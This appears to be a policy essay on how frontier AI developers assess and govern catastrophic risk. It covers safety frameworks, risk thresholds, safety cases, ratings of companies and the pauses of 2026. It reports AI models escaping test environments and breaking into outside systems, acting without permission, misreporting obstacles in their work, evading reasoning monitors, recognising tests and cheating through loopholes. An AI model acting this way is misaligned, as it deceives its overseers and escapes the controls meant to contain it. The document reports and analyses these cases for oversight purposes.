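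A company usually writes its own version of this process into a safety framework, a policy that covers all its frontier models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in detail what a good process contains. Most of them work at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and they borrow heavily from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They found it striking that the companies' early policies generally ignored the literature on risk management.

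### From hazards to incident reports

| Step | Document or decision it yields |
|---|---|
| Identify hazards | A risk register, which lists each danger and the manager responsible for it |
| Set thresholds | Limits in the safety framework, fixed before testing |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | An evaluation report |
| Choose mitigations | A plan that matches safeguards to test results |
| Estimate residual risk | A safety case or risk report for the particular model |
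| Decide | A recorded decision to release, restrict, delay or cancel |
| Monitor after release | Regular measurements, and a new assessment when they change |
| Report incidents | A report to a regulator, an industry body or the public |

Developers start with published lists of risks. Campos and colleagues would let them drop a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply. Testers then probe the model without a list, because lists contain only risks that someone has already thought of. For example, a developer might worry about the biological knowledge a model picks up in training but overlook that a model able to read very long documents can also use knowledge its user supplies to help that user. For each serious danger, the developer writes out, step by step, how the model's help could lead to harm.

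In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. On that basis it tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Requiring a risk to be measurable is questionable, because a danger can be severe and still have no good test. OpenAI puts several such dangers in a separate group for research, including models that deliberately underperform.

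The developer next decides how much risk it will tolerate and expresses that limit in measurable terms. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must reach a specified level of computer security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Fixing any two of the tolerated risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. In practice, developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so capability is the main thing they can adjust, and they may have to hold a model back because they cannot protect it any better.

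Testing has to find the most a model can do, since attackers will work to get past its refusals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists this among the features companies' policies share. Campos and colleagues want testers to work as hard as the likely attackers would, and to repeat the tests at set intervals and whenever training computation has grown by a set amount.

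Mitigations include containment measures, which protect the model's weights from theft and stop an agent from leaving its test environment, and deployment measures, such as filters on user requests and checks on customers' identities. If a model is capable of serious harm, Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that it will not do that harm. They wrote in early 2025 that no method could yet provide strong evidence of this for large language models. If the safeguards fall short of the target, development stops until they reach it. Once the safeguards meet the target, the developer estimates the residual risk and enters it in the register beside the original risk.

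Someone must then decide which safeguards to adopt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. (OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).) The advisers come from across the company, but the leaders who decide are also responsible for its revenue. Campos and colleagues would add a chief risk officer who makes no product decisions and auditors who report to the board instead of to management.

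Such a process can end in a decision not to release the model, as when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and pushed ahead without permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision normal business because users would not have liked the model. Safety and sales therefore both favored cancellation, so the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

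After release, the developer keeps measuring the model's abilities and safeguards, for example by counting how often users get past the filters each month. It also reports serious failures outside the company so that others can learn from them. This reporting can be very slow, as the long gaps between incidents and disclosures in 2026 show.

Most of these steps don't have to delay a release. Campos and colleagues propose that developers finish the scenarios, the thresholds and the plan for safeguards before the main training run, and leave measurement and open-ended testing for later. Starting early helps because strong security takes a long time to build, and a team that discovers a problem a week before launch is under pressure to explain it away.

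### Thresholds on risk and on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on risk itself from limits on proxies for risk. A risk threshold combines a probability with a severity. For example, it might require that a release not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than one in a million. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as guiding an untrained person through the production of a known weapon. A compute threshold is set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training, as in California's law.

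Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can measure capabilities, for example by giving a model an exam and counting the correct answers. The risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, how skilled they are and how well hospitals or network defenders would respond, but developers have little information about these factors. Governments have some of it, including intelligence on hostile groups, while companies know what their models can do and how customers use them.

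Capability thresholds are convenient, but one set without a risk estimate could correspond to almost any level of danger. A company might unknowingly accept a thousand times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons and spend its safety budget on the wrong risks. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies tended to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe without asking how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict.

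In one recommended process, the company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on for its decisions. The company also considers risk estimates, but does not treat them as decisive because they are still poor.

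OpenAI's levels are capability thresholds. "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open new ones, but neither includes a probability. In December 2026 the company suggested limits that are even less directly related to risk. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared limits on superintelligent systems to start from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures and that the measure does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Perplexity could help identify models that need closer examination, as a compute threshold does, but it is a poor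 measure of whether a model is dangerous.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries do set limits on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues collected examples, some of which appear here.

| Activity | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour | No separate figure |
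| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| British transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Nobody could confirm that rate by counting crashes, because a fleet of 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 33 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and multiply those probabilities. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion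 hours.

A developer can't easily multiply failure probabilities this way for a frontier model. Two filters that screen users' requests may both miss the same cleverly worded question, especially if they rely on similar models, so the developer can't treat their failures as independent. Attackers also look for weak points in the safeguards and tell others about them, whereas aircraft parts fail without anyone trying to make them fail.

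A regulator also has to decide whether a risk limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. A nuclear regulator can set a limit for each plant and look at who lives within a certain distance, but an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere, and many developers release several models a year. If ten companies each release four models, and each model carries a yearly risk of one in ten million, the total yearly risk is four in a million. The regulator also has to choose a baseline. If each developer counts only the danger its model adds to what rivals already offer, all of them can justify reckless releases by pointing to one another.

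So the numbers cannot be applied directly to AI, and they are probably partly political choices, since the British and Swiss limits for the same death toll differ by a factor of 100,000. The two-limit structure is easier to apply. Under British safety law, risks above the upper limit are intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them. Between the limits, a company must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". An AI regulator could use the same structure with rough risk estimates and revise the limits as the estimates improved. Both Koessler and Campos think regulators should ultimately set the limits.

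### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose an engineer claims that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. A successful trial with 60 tonnes is evidence, and the argument is the engineer's explanation of why one summer trial on a new bridge shows that it will hold in winter and in thirty years.

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety cases spread after accidents in other industries led people to doubt the older approach, in which a company followed design rules and seldom had to ask whether the whole system was safe. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI and described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe,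 that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for its safety.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a document that states an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The paper's sketch of a safety case defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, plus some extra training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case. A reviewer examines the safety case before it goes to the decision-maker, and both assume the system is unsafe until they find the argument for its safety convincing.

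A safety framework covers all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one. The safety case must also include a justification for the framework itself, because showing that a model stayed below the company's capability threshold isn't enough if that threshold was set at the wrong level.

### A short case for a model and biological weapons

Imagine a company that wants to offer a new model to the public over the internet. The model refuses dangerous questions about biology, and automated monitors suspend suspicious accounts. The company claims that, in the year after release, the model will add less than one in ten million to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Its case might look like this:

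| Claim | Evidence | What the argument must explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds little to what an attacker could learn elsewhere | Expert grading; a trial of novices with and without the model | Why the trial resembles a real attempt |
| The safeguards block nearly all the help it could give | Attempts by outside testers to get past them | Why attackers will do no better than the testers |
| Nobody will steal the weights and run the model without safeguards | A security audit | Why the audit covers the likely thieves |
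| Few people will attempt an attack | Police and intelligence assessments | Why the number will not rise after release |

If nobody steals the weights, the added yearly risk is roughly

$$R = N \times q \times \Delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of serious attempts in a year, $q$ is the share of attackers who get help past the safeguards, and $\Delta$ is how much that help raises each one's chance of success. Take ten attempts, one attacker in a hundred getting through, and a rise of one in a thousand. These are invented figures, but the resulting risk of one in 10,000 is a thousand times too high for the company's claim. To meet the target with the same number of attackers and the same rise, the safeguards could let through only one attacker in 100,000.

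When testers record no failures in $n$ independent attempts, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 attempts without a failure. The trial of novices has the same problem on a smaller scale. If 100 people use the model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be 3%, thirty times the rise assumed above.

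The weakest step is inferring how often attackers will succeed from how often testers do. More test attempts would help only if testers used the methods attackers will use. One person who finds a way past the safeguards can also publish it, and the share of attackers who get through may then jump from one in 100,000 to nearly all. By comparison, misjudging the number of attackers by a factor of ten changes the estimate only tenfold.

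Feakins and colleagues found much the same gap in a published safety case on cyberattacks. Its diagram placed evidence directly beneath the claim that the system posed no risk of a new kind of attack, without an argument connecting the two.

The exercise is still useful because it shows where extra safety would come from. Removing dangerous biology from the training data lowers $\Delta$ for everyone, including someone who gets past the filters. Limiting access to vetted laboratories makes it harder for most attackers to reach the model. A company that can show its model gives no useful help hardly needs to argue that its safeguards work, but it will lose that option as its models improve.

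### Who has to prove safety

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that a company building or deploying high-risk AI should bear the burden of showing that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Reporting that its tests had found nothing alarming would not be enough. The evidence would cover both the model and the organisation, including the company's information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

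In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on documentation practices from older industries. The DO-178C standard for aviation software requires documents that let an auditor trace the software through its whole life. They argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. The method transfers only in part, because nobody can point to the part of a language model that makes it refuse a request the way an engineer can point to the lines of code that lower an aircraft's landing gear. A developer can at least record which data it used, which tests it ran, which risks it knowingly accepted and who approved them.

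Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, where formal compliance hid a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written merely to approve what a company has already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern is reasonable, because a person whose job is to argue that a product is safe will tend to find reasons to say so. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers preparing a proper safety case gather evidence about hazards throughout development, so the problem is writing it at the end. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think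 they do.

OpenAI has moved towards using safety cases. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases were a non-binding goal. Mowshowitz doubted that this would be enough but thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of its present practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

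According to InfoCom, OpenAI suggested in December that companies across the industry should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but it left open who would enforce this and what role governments would have. Such a requirement has little force unless someone can find that a company has failed to meet it. In September, OpenAI had proposed international technical standards that would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports.

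### What tests can miss

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The testers may have used poor prompts, or users may later connect the model to tools that didn't exist during testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a version of this problem that OpenAI met in 2026, when it gave a few employees a model that could work on one task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

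This supports the company's old argument that people learn about dangers through use. It also shows that a company can learn about some of them with a small group before public release. Buhl's sketch addresses the foreseeable part of the problem by allowing for future improvement, and a gradual release limits the damage from the rest.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so test results can give a false picture of how they behave otherwise, and more testing of the same kind won't correct it. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels at which this would block further progress. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The guidelines would keep that reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score the model in training, because a model penalised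 for what it writes may learn to leave things out.

These remedies are partial, because a model need not write down everything that affects its behaviour, and OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If a developer can no longer tell whether a good test result is genuine, it cannot use the result as evidence that the model is well behaved, and its safety case has to rest on containment and restricted access.

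### Estimating risk without accidents

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged the methods for assessing general-purpose AI too immature for good quantitative analysis. In the worked example above, a plausible change in any input moves the answer by a factor of ten or more. A company that wants to release a model can therefore choose inputs that put the risk just below the limit.

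Any release depends on a judgement of this kind, and a written estimate at least lets others challenge its assumptions. To make the estimate harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues would split a scenario into steps and give each one to a different assessor, so that no one can aim for a convenient total. They would also collect data on near misses and small harms, as aviation does. The incidents of 2026 can help estimate how often agents escape a test environment and how quickly staff notice. They provide almost no evidence about biological attacks, so estimates of that risk will depend on expert judgement for a long time.

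A risk estimate of one in ten million for a frontier model is not credible as a measurement, but it can serve as a target that shows how far the evidence falls short. Decisions will have to rely on capability thresholds with generous margins, and on comparisons that need less precision, such as whether a particular safeguard halves the risk at a reasonable cost.

### Harm before the release decision

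A check made when a model goes on sale would have missed the breach of Hugging Face, and would also miss the theft of weights from a model that no customer had used. Kierans and colleagues add that companies may use their best models internally for long periods to speed up their own research, giving the models wide permissions and running them where regulators cannot see them.

Feakins and colleagues see a related flaw in most work on AI safety cases, which focuses on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made from the design stage onwards, and test flights confirm only part of that safety. A safety case should likewise begin before training, when a developer can still change the data or choose a design that is easier to monitor.

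Company policies have covered the stages before release unevenly. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, but requires them during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies its risk assessment to internal use only "in some cases". In August, after the breach, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

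The November policy replaces a single decision at release with several. A model starts in research, isolated from the live internet, then goes to employees for practical work and finally to customers, with a safety review before each move. During the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break the isolation. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" be involved in the judgements, so the policy does not require anyone independent of the research team to examine each one.

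Monitoring also has to lead to action quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent gained limited internet access in September. It also reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time to give the order, and nobody at OpenAI noticed the July problem in time.

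## How far the developers' own commitments have held

A formal process before release protects the public only if companies carry it out, and for most of the period since 2023 only their own promises obliged them to. The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul text contains no penalty for missing that deadline. More than two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, its former name, as having no published framework. It also advises Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full one.

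### What each policy promises

The five best-known American developers have all published policies. The table lists what each company promises about the most dangerous models and the main way it can get out of that promise.

| Developer | Policy | Promise | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay a highly capable model that lacks adequate safeguards, in two defined situations | No promise to delay in any other situation |
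| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Leaders can reject the safety advisers' recommendation; a rival's release can justify weaker requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (2024, since updated) | Review the safeguards before releasing a model that reaches a critical capability level | Google says its adoption may depend on what other developers do |
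| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025, since expanded) | Stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and no safeguard would prevent it | A danger that rivals' models already pose may not count as unique |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025, since updated) | Keep certain test results below numerical limits | No procedure connects a breach of the limits to a decision about release |

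The last entry is the judgement of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Numerical limits can be lenient. In the August 2025 version of its policy, xAI committed to keeping its models' rate of lying on an honesty test below 50%.

OpenAI's escape clause is more restrictive than the table suggests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not raise the overall level of risk. When it announced the clause, OpenAI also promised to confirm that the situation had changed and to publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Relaxing the requirements without disclosing it would therefore breach the policy. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had risen, and a company under pressure from a competitor is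 badly placed to make that judgment.

If several companies adopt such clauses, each can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards. Companies can do the same when each counts only the risk that its own model adds.

### Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. From September 2023, its policy committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the danger thresholds, or if the company had added stronger safeguards and retested it. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite that omits the unconditional promise.

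In the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

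The arithmetic of delay gives the objection about careless rivals some force, but Anthropic could have kept its promise and added an exception for cases where a careless rival was close behind. Instead, it made continuing the default, and it commits to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has its own risks under control.

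If Anthropic builds a model able to replace its whole research staff and has doubts about its safeguards, whether it has promised to wait depends on its lead over rivals. If it clearly leads the field, it must wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If a rival with poor safeguards is two weeks behind, it has made no promise to wait. If it cannot tell how far behind the rival is, it will use its "best judgment", and it expects to lack the necessary information in many cases. These promises apply only to models "highly capable" enough to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so they would not cover a model that fell short of this but could help make a biological weapon. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

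Anthropic had already been changing the policy in smaller ways. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left staff too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, eight days before it launched the first model that needed its stronger security standard, it changed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the standard was mainly for threats that involve many users, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. It gave a plausible reason for each change, but a company can always find a plausible reason if it is free to rewrite its rules just before they apply. Other revisions strengthened the policy. Since April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit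 Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, has been able to demand an outside review.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. The reports must cover the company's most significant internal models as well as its products, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic defends a decision mainly by pointing out that other companies' models are dangerous too, the board and the trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

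In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, a British AI policy institute, welcome the extra information but note that it still depends largely on what the company chooses to report. They fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, though on balance they think honesty about constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice". A regulator is indeed better off knowing that a company will not stop alone than relying on a promise the company would break. But the change also weakens the case for leaving the decision to the company, since Anthropic now writes that outside bodies should judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

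Anthropic has kept some promises about disclosure. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Writing a report costs far less than delaying a product, so this is weak evidence about how the company would behave if keeping a promise threatened its revenue.

### What the ratings measure

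The Future of Life Institute published the most recent broad assessment, an index of nine companies, in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a company questionnaire, and sorted it into 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4, to produce the scores below.

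| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

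The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have anything durable to replace it. Readers can check the reviewers' finding against the companies' policies, so it is more reliable than the grades. Each expert chose how to weight each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades secret, so OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect a change in its conduct or a difference of opinion among graders.

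The grades cover both published policies and conduct. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but the reviewers marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. Z.ai has not published its framework, and it got a D- largely because of the Chinese rules it operates under. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. For example, the institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, based on evidence collected about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

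The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it is not a neutral party. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation launched in early 2026. Its largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk, whose company xAI received an F, was an early donor. Several of the graders also campaign for stricter rules. These interests could make every grade too low, but they explain less well why Anthropic scores eight times as high as Mistral.

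SaferAI, the French non-profit whose staff helped write the risk-management process described earlier, judges only the published frameworks. Its 2025 study scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from older dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. SaferAI scores companies against its own idea of good risk management, so the low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. The 52% is more informative, because a company could reach it by matching what competitors had already promised.

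Wang and colleagues (2025) looked instead at whether companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023, on matters such as outside testing and protection of model weights. The sixteen companies scored a little above half on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven scored zero on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues could count only conduct that companies had disclosed, so a zero may mean poor security or merely silence about it. Outsiders cannot tell which, and that is itself a failing in a public commitment.

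Testing the models avoids having to trust documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a comparison that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched in December 2026. One test measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, two Anthropic models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. However, two other Google models came first in resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page. A company can evidently have one model that resists manipulation well and another that cheats in most cases, and a single grade for the company would hide this.

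Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to the industry. It developed new tests with Nvidia, which makes its own models, and its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the board's safety committee.

### The pauses of 2026

Some companies stopped work in 2026, even though it hurt them. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if a model reached the Critical level for hacking, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level.

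On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many Astra and hacking-related workloads remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Work that already met the standard continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and began supplying Astra to selected customers two days later.

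OpenAI's framework clearly changed its behavior, since the August finding led to stricter isolation for Astra and monitoring whenever the model used tools. But read strictly, "halt further development" would mean stopping all work on Astra until the new safeguards existed. OpenAI instead continued some of the work while it wrote the missing standard, which took less than four weeks, and then judged that it had met it. The clause slowed the company down for a few weeks, but OpenAI decided when the slowdown ended.

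OpenAI and the Financial Times also disagree about whether the company still has a team to apply the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it watches, and it reports that the new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the July breach through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the system with that breach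 in mind, so success on the replay was to be expected. Better evidence came in September, when the system flagged a new escape within 15 minutes and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later.

Anthropic also paused some of its work. On 31 August, after finding that its models had entered outside systems during tests, it announced that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

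Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI by nearly two months. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In release documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that the new model behaves much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. In some tests it is also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

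OpenAI held back one model partly because of how it reported to users, then released a successor, GPT-6.2, that was in one respect less candid than the version already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than the cancelled model. But the episode suggests that OpenAI judged what was good enough at the time and had no fixed standard of honesty that a release had to meet.

The pauses show that developers will sometimes give up time or money for safety, but they are much weaker evidence that written commitments bind. Most of the pauses followed a breach, and in each case the company chose what to stop and when to start again. A developer short of money or about to be overtaken by a rival could have chosen differently without breaking any rule that an outsider could enforce.

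### Who decided about Mythos

Whether Anthropic chose well is a separate question from Guirado's complaint that Anthropic alone judged Mythos and chose who could use it. The company explained its choice when it announced the model in April 2026. The skill that lets a defender find a security flaw also lets an attacker find it, and Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same skill soon. It therefore wanted the makers of widely used software to have time to fix their products, and wanted better safeguards before it offered such a model to everyone.

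These are good reasons. A flaw repaired at Apple or Microsoft protects hundreds of millions of people who have never heard of the programme. A public release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders, and keeping it entirely secret would have left the flaws in place for the next company's model to find. An independent regulator might well have ordered something similar.

METR tested an early version of the model in March, and Anthropic said that it had discussed the model with American officials. Guirado, writing in Persuasion, therefore overstates how isolated the decision was when she writes that no independent body evaluated the model. Her main point, however, is about the right to veto the decision, which neither METR nor the officials had.

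The partners included Amazon and Nvidia, which have both invested in Anthropic. They were sensible choices on technical grounds, since much of the world's computing depends on them. But early access to a tool that finds flaws in every major operating system is also commercially valuable. A small hospital or a foreign water company that was left off the list had nobody to appeal to. A public body making the same selection would normally have to publish its criteria and hear objections.

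Anthropic's own policy also gave little guidance, because none of its four danger thresholds covers cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and one covers automated research. The industry's best-known act of restraint in 2026 therefore depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders rather than a written threshold. Other leaders, or the same leaders in worse circumstances, might have released the model, and the policy would not have stopped them.

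Guirado wants independent evaluators to test such a model before deployment, developers to publish their risks in a standard form, and the law to protect employees who raise concerns. Mandatory testing would have added less in this case than she implies, because Anthropic had already found the danger and acted on it. It would add most where a developer had not looked hard for dangers, or had found them and decided to release the model anyway.

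### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six chief executives signed an accord with President Trump on superintelligence. The Associated Press names them as Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia. The companies committed to maintain internal controls, to have internal and external auditors assess their safety, and to make a board committee responsible for it. The accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing".

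No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and at a Senate hearing the next day Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, replied that companies could decide to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan reports. Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, told the same hearing that voluntary measures would not protect critical infrastructure. The record supports them, since four of the companies that signed had already weakened earlier promises to pause and faced no penalty beyond bad publicity and a lower grade.

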